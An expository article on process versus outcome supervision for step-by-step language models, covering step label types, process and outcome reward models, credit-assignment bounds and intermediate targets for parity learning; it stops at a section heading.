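# Process supervision and outcome supervision: how a few human labels on intermediate steps change what sequence models learn

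## Sequences, steps and the two kinds of supervision

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of training a model that reaches its result in several steps. Outcome supervision judges only the final result, for example by checking whether the answer matches a key. Process supervision uses the intermediate steps, either by judging steps the model wrote or by giving it correct steps to copy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) made the first broad experimental comparison of the two on a language task, training models on grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used competition mathematics and published PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements of single steps.

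Outcome supervision takes far less human work than process supervision. A program can check a final answer against the key, but someone who understands the problem has to read a solution line by line to judge its steps. Most projects therefore have outcomes for many sequences and human judgements for only a few steps in a few of them. The effect of those judgements on what a model learns depends first on what each one records.

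### A model that writes step by step

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, uses the word *policy* for a rule that turns a situation into a choice of action. A language model solving a problem fits this description. The situation is the problem together with the steps so far, the action is the next step, and the policy $\pi$ gives each possible next step a probability:

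$$s_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $s_t$ is the step at position $t$. Because the model samples, it can write a different solution to the same problem on every run. Each step becomes part of the input for all later steps, so the model may build on an early mistake.

What counts as one step is a matter of convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. The models' own paragraph breaks were too uneven to use as steps, because some solutions were split into fragments and others packed several inferences into one block, so a second language model had to insert new breaks before annotation. Steps don't have to be text. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies the same formalism to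 a factory line, where the state is the condition of a workpiece, an action is a machine setting, and the final inspection supplies the outcome.

Suppose the task is to compute (3+5)×2−4, and the model writes:

1. 3 + 5 = 9
2. 9 × 2 = 18
3. 18 − 4 = 12

The correct answer is 12, so the outcome label is "right". But two steps are wrong, since 3+5 is 8 and 18−4 is 14, and the errors happen to cancel.

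Real models produce solutions of this kind too. In one problem from Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses every two days. Their model reached the correct answer, 12, using the false step "there are 2 days in a day". They measure such cases with the *trace error* rate, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. In ProcessBench, whose solutions come from open Qwen and LLaMA models of 2024 and earlier, that share was 3.5% on grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. These percentages are specific to those models, but the rate rose with problem difficulty for every one of them.

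### What a step label records

A *step label* is any judgement, human or estimated, attached to one point in a sequence. The term covers at least three different quantities, and the arithmetic example shows how they differ. The last column of the table holds *intermediate targets*, which give the correct content of each step for the model to imitate and so are not judgements.

| Step written | Local label | Prefix label | Value label | Intermediate target |
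|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 9 | wrong | wrong | low | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 9 × 2 = 18 | right | wrong | low | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| 18 − 4 = 12 | wrong | wrong | 1 | 16 − 4 = 12 |

A *local label* records whether a step is valid given what came before it, as defined, for example, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Twice nine is eighteen, so step 2 passes. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a fault in the step itself, such as the miscalculations in steps 1 and 3, a "native" error. They call a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise, such as step 2, an "accumulation" error.

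Annotators differ on how to label a step that follows correctly from an earlier error. The guidelines of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, recognise local validity, but they mark a step as incorrect if it treats an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument. Under that rule, 9×2=18 is incorrect because it builds on an earlier mistake. Two datasets that both label "step correctness" can therefore label the same step differently. Lightman and colleagues also let annotators label a step neutral, rather than positive or negative, if it was technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

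A *prefix label* records whether every step up to and including the current one is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses prefix labels, arguing that later steps inherit an earlier error, so their individual correctness is ill-defined. Once a prefix is wrong, every longer prefix is also wrong, so the prefix labels of a whole solution record only the position of the first error, if there is one. A solution of $T$ steps therefore has $T+1$ possible patterns of prefix labels, compared with $2^T$ patterns of local labels. For 20 steps, that is 21 patterns compared with about a million.

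A drawback of the strict reading of a prefix label is that a solution stays wrong to the end even if the model corrects itself. Suppose the model had written "wait, 3+5=8, so the product is 16" after 9×2=18. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) would count the solution as valid again from that point, because the reasoning it now relies on contains no unresolved error. Current reasoning models do revise their work this way, so the choice of reading affects many labels. It doesn't affect the original example, in which nothing is repaired and the second slip hides the first.

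A *value label* looks forward. It is the chance that the model reaches a correct final result from this point:

$$V_t^{\pi}(s) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(R = 1 \mid S_t = s),$$

in Emadi's notation, where $S_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $R = 1$ stands for a correct result. Nobody can read this number off the page. The usual way to estimate it is with *rollouts*, continuations sampled from a given point to the end of the sequence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, sample eight per step and turn them into a label in two ways. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that reach the right answer; the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Say that seven of eight rollouts from "3+5=9" compute accurately and end at 14, while one slips and ends at 12. The soft label is then 1/8, and the hard label declares the step good.

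After the third step the value is 1 because the solution has reached the correct answer, 12, even though the prefix still contains the error. Conversely, a correct first step in a hard problem can have a value near zero if the model seldom manages the rest. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore insist on distinguishing correctness from value. Correctness is a fixed property of the step, so 3+5=9 is false whichever model generates the rollouts. The value label changes with a better or worse model because it forecasts how often that model will reach the right answer.

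Intermediate targets contain more information than any of these judgements. If the first step gives 9 when the correct value is 8, the label "wrong" only rules out 9. Somebody has to know the correct value to provide it as a target.

### Three uses of supervision

Imitation is the simplest method. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a policy so that it gives a higher probability to a chosen text. This is process supervision by intermediate targets if the text is the full correct working (8, then 16, then 12), and outcome supervision if the text is only "12". A model can also supply its own examples. It writes many solutions, a program keeps those with a correct final answer, and training makes the model more likely to write similar solutions. Uesato and colleagues call a repeated version of this "Final-Answer RL". It takes between one and four tokens (word fragments) of human-supplied label per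 problem, compared with hundreds for a worked solution. However, it would also keep the 9, 18, 12 solution and teach the model to reproduce it, while a filter that used step labels would reject that solution.

The second use leaves the policy alone and trains another model to score its work. An *outcome reward model*, or ORM, learns from final-result labels to score whole solutions. A *process reward model*, or PRM, learns to score each step. In both cases training typically minimises the same penalty,

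$$-\sum_{t} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the label, $r_t$ is the model's score between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the labelled points. For an ORM in its plainest form there is one such point, the end. The penalty grows without limit as the score approaches certainty in the wrong direction.

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and a trained reward model picks the one it scores highest. A PRM needs a rule for combining its step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. If a PRM scores each of the three steps 0.1 in the faulty solution and 0.9 in a clean one, the products are 0.001 and about 0.73. An ORM that predicted its labels perfectly would score the two solutions equally.

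The names ORM and PRM can mislead because they describe what a model scores, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, therefore distinguish from the form of the data. Math-Shepherd is a PRM, but its labels come from rollouts and an answer key, not from human judgements of steps. In Uesato and colleagues' ORM, the training label at every step is the eventual outcome, so its score in mid-solution estimates value. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that the literature uses "PRM" both for models of step correctness and for models of eventual success. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, train one model with a separate output for each. Before comparing two PRMs, it therefore helps to know which of the labels in the table above each one learned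 from.

The remaining use is to train the policy with the judgement as a reward. The policy writes a solution, and training raises the probability of solutions that receive a higher reward than usual. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum over steps, $\sum_t r_t$. The faulty solution receives the full outcome reward, so training makes "3+5=9" more likely. With local labels as step rewards, it receives 1 out of a possible 3, and with prefix labels it receives 0. When Wang and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, their PRM gave a reward after each step, whereas an ORM usually gives one only at the end.

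How step rewards combine into a score for the whole solution is a modelling choice. Jia and colleagues define the final reward as the sum of the step rewards. Emadi considers tasks that succeed only if every step is valid, so the result is the product of the step labels. An answer checker fits neither rule in the arithmetic example. It gives full marks to the solution with local labels 0, 1, 0, which sum to 1 and have a product of 0, and the same marks to the clean solution, whose labels sum to 3.

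### Sparse labels

Under either kind of supervision, the learner has the complete text of every solution, but judgements of the steps may be missing in several ways.

Often only a few sequences have step labels. Uesato and colleagues collected human labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 of the 7,118 problems in their training set. Gan and colleagues use one set of solutions with step labels and a second set with only outcomes, and each training batch contains three examples from the second set for every one from the first.

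Labels can also cover only some of the steps in a sequence. Gan and colleagues' notation allows this by giving each solution its own set of labelled positions. Emadi defines a regular version, *k-step supervision*, in which every k-th step has a label. At k = 1 this is almost full process supervision, and once k reaches the length of the sequence, only the outcome is labelled. The gap between labels matters because of the *critical horizon*, Emadi's term for the greatest distance from the final result at which a step can still be judged from outcomes with a given amount of data.

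For most of PRM800K, annotators labelled the steps of each solution in order and stopped at the first error. Lightman and colleagues chose this method partly to keep their comparison of outcome and process supervision clean. Both then give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Stopping there also saves the annotators' time. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes the resulting label sequences as either all ones or a run of ones ending in a single zero.

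For 9, 18, 12, the annotator marks the first line "wrong" and stops. Projects differ in how they handle the other two lines. Lightman and colleagues leave such steps unlabelled. Uesato and colleagues label them all "wrong", which is valid for prefix labels because the first error makes every later prefix wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes the steps from the data. None of these treatments recovers the local labels, so the data doesn't record that 9×2=18 was a sound inference.

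*Label coverage* is the share of sequences and steps that have a step label, and which ones they are. Which ones matters because the labelled steps are rarely a random sample. Stopping at the first error leaves out only the later steps of faulty solutions. Uesato and colleagues had people label only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, to get the most from their budget.

*Data coverage* is a different matter: how well the training data contain the situations that the trained policy will meet. Jia and colleagues measure it with a quantity called the state-action concentrability coefficient,

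$$C = \max_{t}\ \sup_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_t,a_t)},$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the probability that the trained policy arrives at a given situation and takes a given action there, and $d^{\text{data}}$ is the same probability for the policy that produced the data. The coefficient is the worst such ratio anywhere in the sequence. If the trained policy opens with "3+5=9" in 10% of its attempts and the data-producing policy did so in 1%, the ratio for that step is 10. If the data-producing policy never wrote it, the ratio is infinite.

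Suppose a file contains ten thousand solutions that all begin "3+5=8", with a human label on every line. Its label coverage is complete, so hiring more annotators would not increase it, but the file has no example of what follows when the first result is 9. A file of varied solutions with many errors, labeled only with final results, may have excellent data coverage despite having no step labels.

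## What a final outcome reveals about early steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps in a sequence caused its result. A failed solution gets the same mark whether it contains one error or twenty. A learner that has only outcomes must compare many attempts to find steps that are followed by success more often than others. The number of attempts this takes depends on what happens between a step and the final outcome.

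Suppose that no later step can repair an error, and that a model gets each of the 50 steps after the first one right with probability 0.95. A wrong first step then never ends in success, and a right one does with probability $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%. Anyone who tries the right first step once will most likely see a failure and learn almost nothing from it. The chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ trials is $1-(1-0.077)^n$, which passes 95% at 38 trials, whereas a person who can judge the first step by reading it needs to do so only once. If the later steps succeed with probability 0.90 each, only 0.5% of the attempts that begin correctly succeed, and it takes about 580 trials. With 100 later steps at 0.95, it takes about 505.

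### How the signal decays

Emadi's signal decay bound, from February 2026, covers a much wider range of cases. It compares the hypothesis that step $t$ in a sequence of $H$ steps is valid with the hypothesis that it contains an error. Everything after step $t$ works the same way under both. Emadi tracks what he calls the abstract state, the part of the situation that matters for the result. In a proof, this would be the statements established so far and what remains to be shown, however the model has worded them.

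Each hypothesis gives a probability distribution over the abstract state just after step $t$. The symbol $\Delta^2$ stands for the distance between the two distributions, measured by the χ²-divergence:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)}.$$

This divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Later steps blur the difference when a sound state and a faulty one can both lead to the same next state, because an observer who sees only that next state can't be sure which came before. The contraction coefficient $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the divergence that can remain after one step. A chain that switches between two states, good and bad, with probability $p$ at each step has a coefficient of $(1-2p)^2$, so all the divergence remains at $p=0$, at most 64% at $p=0.1$, and none at $p=0.5$. In the fatal-error example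 with a success rate of 0.95, $\eta$ is at most 0.95.

After step $t$ there are $H-t$ steps left, and each multiplies the divergence by at most $\eta$. If $R$ is the final pass or fail, then

$$\chi^2\big(P_R^{(0)}\,\|\,P_R^{(1)}\big) \le \eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2 ,$$

where the superscripts 0 and 1 mark the two hypotheses. The number of observations needed to tell two distributions apart grows as their divergence shrinks. In Emadi's version, a test whose false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon$ needs

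$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

independent outcomes.

For example, suppose one way of starting a solution is right 60% of the time and another 50%, with the same 50 later steps at 0.95. Then $\Delta^2$ is 0.04. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a minimum of 20 labels if someone judges the first step directly, and 263 if the learner sees only final results. The ratio is again about 13, or $1/0.95^{50}$.

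Turning the inequality round gives the critical horizon. For a fixed number of outcomes $n$, the bound requires $\eta^{H-t} \ge (1-\epsilon)^2/(n\Delta^2)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln \eta$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$H-t \;\le\; \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2) - 2\ln(1-\epsilon)}{\ln(1/\eta)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)} .$$

With a million outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the approximation is $\ln(100{,}000)/\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 109 steps. The outcomes can't be used to learn about steps further than that from the end. If $\eta$ is 0.7, the horizon is 32 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes at $\eta=0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. A label partway through the sequence helps much more, because the signal then only has to persist as far as that label.

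The horizon is an upper limit on what outcomes can reveal, and Emadi sometimes concludes more from it than it supports. One of his examples is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and $\Delta^2=0.2$. At $\eta=0.85$ the horizon is 47 stages, so the earliest stages need their own inspection. At $\eta=0.90$ it is 72, and Emadi concludes that testing the finished wafer is enough. Only the conclusion for 0.85 follows from the bound. The coefficient $\eta$ limits how much of the signal can survive a step, and the actual amount may be far smaller. If the final test misses a certain kind of defect, no number of wafers will reveal it. Emadi does construct a chain in which the signal decays exactly as slowly as the bound allows, so the general formula can't be made stricter.

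### Sampling the same point many times

An obvious remedy is to sample several rollouts from the same point and average their results. Emadi borrows a formula from survey sampling to show how much this helps. If the results of any two rollouts have correlation $\rho$, then $W$ rollouts are worth

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $W$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and stops there. At $\rho = 0.2$, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five. Even uncorrelated rollouts would only extend the horizon logarithmically, as any other data does.

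Rollouts on one problem tend to succeed or fail together because the problem is easy or hard for the model, so 16 attempts at one problem are a poor substitute for attempts at 16 problems. The cap of $1/\rho$ therefore applies when rollouts are used to estimate something across many problems, such as whether a certain kind of step helps. It doesn't apply to the value of one particular prefix. Once the text is fixed, separately sampled continuations are independent, and in Emadi's formula for that case the variance falls as $1/W$ without limit. With enough rollouts, a value label can be as precise as anyone wants, but the gap between a good step and a bad one doesn't widen. In the opening example, it is still the difference between 7.7% and zero.

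### How far experiments support the bound

Emadi's numerical checks are small, and he tested the decay itself only on synthetic chains with ten states, up to 40 steps, and $\eta$ set in advance. The computed divergences fell exactly on the predicted curve because the bound holds with equality for the pair of starting distributions he chose. The match therefore confirms the algebra but is not evidence about language models. In a second, more informative synthetic test, with $\eta=0.7$ and 1,000 outcomes per hypothesis, a simple classifier identified the hypothesis 89% of the time when the step was one away from the end. Its accuracy fell to chance at a distance of about 23 steps, slightly short of the predicted limit of 26.

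Emadi tested a language model on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, sampling up to 16 rollouts per problem. The correlation between rollout results was about 0.49. Sixteen rollouts gave as much information as 2.2 independent ones, close to the predicted ceiling of 2.0. He also scored the steps of 50 solutions automatically. Eight solutions had a wrong answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and in six of those eight every step passed. The scoring program checked only whether the arithmetic was consistent, so it missed mistakes in setting up the problem. None of these experiments measured $\eta$ in a language model. The horizons of 32 and 109 steps come from assumed values, and a real model's horizon could be much shorter or longer.

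### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study learning from a fixed set of sequences collected by one policy, where each sequence is labeled only with the sum of its step rewards. They prove that learning from these sums is nearly as good as learning from every step's reward, as long as the data cover what the new policy will do.

Totals can be this informative because the same steps turn up in different combinations. Let three steps have unknown rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and let three sequences each use two of them:

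$$r_1+r_2=1,\qquad r_2+r_3=0,\qquad r_1+r_3=1 .$$

Adding the equations gives $2(r_1+r_2+r_3)=2$, so the three rewards sum to 1. Subtracting each total from 1 gives $r_3=0$, $r_1=1$ and $r_2=0$. The overlaps between sequences determine every reward without any step labels. With only the first sequence, the learner couldn't tell whether the credit belonged to step 1, step 2 or both.

Jia and colleagues do the same with regression. The learner starts with a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

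$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}) - R^{(i)}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action taken there, and $R^{(i)}$ is the total for sequence $i$. The learner then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any algorithm that expects them. Their theorem bounds the error for any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

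$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

$J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward of the policy, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its estimate, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $C$ is the state-action concentrability coefficient from the previous section, the worst-case ratio that measures data coverage.

If $C$ and the size of the class stay fixed, doubling the sequence length always multiplies the data needed by eight. In the fatal-error example, doubling the number of later steps from 50 to 100 multiplies the number of trials by thirteen, and doubling it again to 200 multiplies the trials by about 170.

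The difficult part of the proof is handling errors that cancel. An estimate that gives one step 0.3 too much and another 0.3 too little has the right total, but a different policy might take one of those steps without the other. To rule out serious harm from this, Jia and colleagues consider situations that appear often in the data. Suppose two openings both lead to situation $s$, two endings follow from it, and the data contain all four combinations. If the estimated total is right for all four, both openings must have the same error, and both endings must have the opposite error. The errors therefore still cancel, whatever the new policy does on its way through $s$. They might not cancel in situations that are rare in the data, but the new policy can visit those at most $C$ times as often as the data-collecting policy did.

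The theorem therefore guarantees the total reward of a policy, but the individual step rewards may still be wrong by amounts that always cancel. Someone can use these rewards to choose a good policy but can't reliably use them to find the false line in a proof.

### Where the two results part

Data coverage explains much of the disagreement. In the fatal-error example, a perfect policy always completes 50 steps without an error, while the policy that produced the data does so in 7.7% of its attempts, a ratio of 13. At a success rate of 0.90 per step, the ratio is 194, and in both cases it grows exponentially with length. For this reason, Emadi says his own setting falls outside Jia and colleagues' theorem.

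Their theorem improves on older analyses by comparing the two policies one situation at a time instead of comparing the probabilities of whole sequences. Suppose the data-collecting policy picks at random between two actions at each of 50 steps, the new policy always picks the first, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's is 2 at any single step, but $2^{50}$, about a quadrillion, for the whole sequence. However, this advantage depends on different paths leading to the same situation, which never happens when a language model's situation is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of tokens their coefficient essentially becomes the whole-sequence ratio. For language models, then, the polynomial guarantee needs some way of treating differently worded solutions as the same situation.

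Poor coverage is also a problem for learners that see step rewards. Jia and colleagues show that in the worst case any algorithm needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ sequences to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, whether it gets step rewards or outcome rewards. When $C$ is exponentially large, their result no longer guarantees that outcomes are enough, but this doesn't show that step labels would be enough either.

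The signal can also decay when coverage is good. Suppose the two-state chain switches between good and bad with probability 0.1 at every step. After 50 steps, the chance of ending in the good state differs by only about one part in 70,000 between a good start and a bad one, so outcomes carry almost no information about the first step. Both states still appear about equally often in the data, so $C$ can stay small and the regression theorem applies. The two results are compatible here because an early step that hardly affects the outcome is hard to judge, but misjudging it does little harm. When errors are fatal, by contrast, the early step is hard to judge because later steps fail so often, and it becomes decisive once training has made those later steps reliable.

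The regression theorem also requires the outcome to be the sum of the step rewards. In Emadi's tasks the outcome is a product instead, so a zero could come from one zero factor or several. A pass or fail can be written as a sum by giving each step a reward of 0 except the last, which earns 1 if the answer is right. The theorem then holds, but the regression only recovers those zeros for the earlier steps, and they contain no information about whether 3+5=9 was a mistake.

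Even when a sequence's reward is the sum of its step rewards, it matters whether the learner sees that sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) split each sequence of length $H$ into $m$ equal segments and gave the learner feedback on each one. The feedback was either the noisy sum of the segment's rewards or a binary rating (thumbs up or down), with the probability of a thumbs up rising with that sum along an S-shaped curve. When the learner sees sums, the best achievable loss during learning hardly depends on the number of segments. But with binary ratings, it contains a factor of about $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. The researchers prove that a factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. For 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment and 12 with four.

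The cause is the flat end of the curve. A segment with a total of 9 gets a thumbs up 99.988% of the time and one with a total of 10 gets it 99.995% of the time, so it is almost impossible to tell which is better. If the rewards are scaled so that a whole sequence can't exceed 1, as Jia and colleagues assume, the exponential factor is harmless.

The regression theorem also assumes that the true reward function is in the candidate class $\mathcal R$. A larger class is more likely to contain it but requires more data. If the class allows any yes-or-no reward in each of $k$ situations, it has $2^k$ members, and the logarithm in the bound grows in proportion to $k$. This is manageable for a small factory model, but not when every possible text counts as a separate situation, unless the reward model can generalise from one text to another.

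A model that reads the solution can sometimes generalise in this way. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* analyses a model that writes out its thoughts about a solution, predicts whether the result is correct, and is rewarded only for the prediction. The paper proves a lower bound on how much those thoughts must reveal about the step labels. The bound is high when the predictions are accurate and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. It is lower when the outcome depends less on whether the steps are correct, as in the 9, 18, 12 solution from the previous section. Such solutions are more common on hard problems, so outcome training probably teaches less about steps there.

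### An exponential gap in two steps

Emadi mentions independent, concurrent work that proves an exponential separation between outcome feedback and per-step feedback, using the complexity of function approximation. The description fits a theorem in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie worked on both this paper and the regression theorem. Here the learner works online, choosing its own actions and collecting data as it goes.

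Their task has only two steps. The learner picks a direction $a$ from a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space, one of which is a hidden target $v$. Let $x$ be the alignment between $a$ and $v$, which is 1 for the target and at most 2/3 for every other direction. The average rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + x + \max(0,\,x-\tfrac23)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\,[1-x].$$

The reward for the second step reveals $x$, apart from noise, so each attempt tells the learner how close it is to the target. In the sum, the two $x$ terms cancel:

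$$r_1+r_2 = \tfrac13\big[2+\max(0,\,x-\tfrac23)\big].$$

This is 2/3 for every wrong direction, near or far, and 7/9 for the target. A learner that sees only totals gets no hint of where the target is until it happens to choose it. Chen and colleagues' construction allows about $1.5^{d/2}$ directions, which is some 640 million for $d=100$. With step rewards, the number of attempts grows roughly as $d^2$, which is 10,000 for the same $d$.

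The theorem assumes that the learner already knows how actions lead to situations and that each step reward is a simple ("generalised linear") function of $d$ numbers. The exponent is $d$, which measures how complicated the reward is, and the sequence has only two steps, so this obstacle is separate from signal decay, which comes from sequence length.

The two-step task is also consistent with the regression theorem, because coverage fails there too. Chen and colleagues measure coverage online with a coefficient called coverability, which is the worst ratio under the best possible data distribution. They give an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone. When the coefficient is at most $C_{\text{cov}}$, the number of attempts the algorithm needs grows as $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is within about a factor of $H$ of what a standard method needs when it sees the step rewards.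 In the two-step task, each of the $N$ directions leads to its own situation. The data distribution has to cover all of them, so the coefficient is at least $N$.

An online learner can get stuck on a wrong reward model, a problem that a well-covered dataset avoids. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the true reward is 0.20 for the first step and then 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A rival model gives the first step 0 and the second 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. The rival model correctly predicts a total of 0.39 for B but wrongly ranks B above A. A learner that settles on this model keeps choosing B and never observes A's total of 0.40, which would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the expected future returns together, with a bonus for estimates of high return, which leads it to test those estimates.

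A similar obstacle appears when reinforcement learning starts from a trained language model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, any method that uses only outcome rewards may need a number of reward queries that grows exponentially with the length of the response before it improves much on the base model. This happens when the base model is hardly more likely than random guessing to produce the correct response. If the base model's chance of writing the correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially as the response gets longer, the number of queries grows only polynomially.

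A process reward that gives a prefix label after every token can prevent the number of reward queries from growing exponentially with sequence length. For example, guessing a ten-digit code may take up to ten billion tries if the only feedback is whether the whole code is right, but it takes at most a hundred if each digit is confirmed before the next. These figures count only reward queries, and gradient descent has further limits. Even without prefix labels, a base model that already gets the code right once in a thousand attempts will usually find it within a few thousand tries.

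## How intermediate targets make a task learnable

Even if a label after every digit of a ten-digit code says whether the digits so far are right, a learner has to guess each digit before the label can confirm it. An intermediate target gives the learner the digit. On some tasks, training works with intermediate targets but never gets better than chance without them.

### A task without partial credit

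In hidden-subset parity, the input is a string of $d$ bits, half of which are relevant. The learner doesn't know which half, and must say whether the relevant bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that a neural network can learn this task efficiently from intermediate targets, but that full gradient descent can't learn it efficiently from final answers alone.

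If $d=8$ and the relevant positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, then the input 10110101 has the bits 0, 1, 0 and 1 at those positions. Two of these bits are ones, so the answer is "even".

Knowing the bits at positions 2, 3 and 5 still gives only a 50/50 chance of being right, because the bit at position 8 can flip the answer. A partly correct guess about which positions matter doesn't help either. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and each of the 69 wrong choices gives the right answer on exactly half of the 256 possible inputs. Positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 include three of the correct positions but do no better than positions 1, 4, 6 and 7, so a learner can't tell when it is close. If 16 of 32 bits are relevant, there are about 601 million choices.

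Wies and colleagues break the task up by pairing neighbouring relevant bits. In the example, the bits at positions 2 and 3 have odd parity, and so do the bits at 5 and 8, so the four bits together have even parity. Each result now depends on only two earlier values. To learn the first result, the learner has to find the right pair among 28, or among 496 for a 32-bit string. In longer strings, the pairs combine into groups of four, then eight, and so on up a binary tree, which gives $d/2-2$ intermediate targets.

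### Training on the joined sequence

The method joins the sub-task results to the end of the input and trains a network to predict the next item. For eight bits, the joined sequence has length $T=10$: the input, then the two pair parities. The network makes three predictions, one for each pair and one for the final answer. The loss is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T-d}\sum_{t=d}^{T}\log\big(1+e^{-y_t s_t}\big),$$

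where $y_t$ is the correct next value, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $s_t$ is the network's output. A term is close to zero if the output has the right sign and is large, and it grows if the sign is wrong. The sum starts at position $d$ because the input bits are random and there is nothing to learn from predicting them.

During training, the network always reads the correct earlier results, even where its own predictions were wrong. The name for this practice is *teacher forcing*. At test time there are no correct results to read, so the network has to build on its own predictions, and an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Wies and colleagues bound the damage with a short lemma:

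$$\Pr[\text{final answer wrong at test time}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=d}^{T}\Pr[\text{step } t \text{ wrong under teacher forcing}].$$

If the network would get every step right when given the correct earlier results, as in training (teacher forcing), then its first prediction is correct, so the second step gets the same input as in training, and so on to the end. The final answer can therefore be wrong only if at least one step would also be wrong under teacher forcing. The probability of that is at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. With 128 input bits there are 63 predictions, so if each has an error rate of 0.1%, the final answer is wrong at most 6.3% of the time.

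The lemma counts every solution with a mistake as failed, so it holds even though the training data never show what to do after a mistake. But its bound is useful only when error rates are low, because a bound above 100% guarantees nothing. For 50 steps with an error rate of 5% each, the bound is 250%.

The main theorem combines this lemma with an earlier result on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Suppose each sub-task depends on at most $N$ earlier positions through a polynomial of low degree. A sufficiently wide network then reaches an average error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after about

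$$n \approx \left(\frac{\phi + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates, where $\phi$ measures how complicated the sub-tasks are. It contains the factor $T^{\,16+3N+\deg}$, with $\deg$ the degree of the polynomial. For a pair parity, $N$ and the degree are both 2, so the factor is $T^{24}$. This is polynomial in the length of the sequence, which is what the theorem needs, but it is far too large to predict how long real training takes.

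The same argument covers much more than parity. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time can be written as a circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each. If every gate's output is an intermediate target, each step is simple and the theorem applies.

### Why gradient descent fails on final answers

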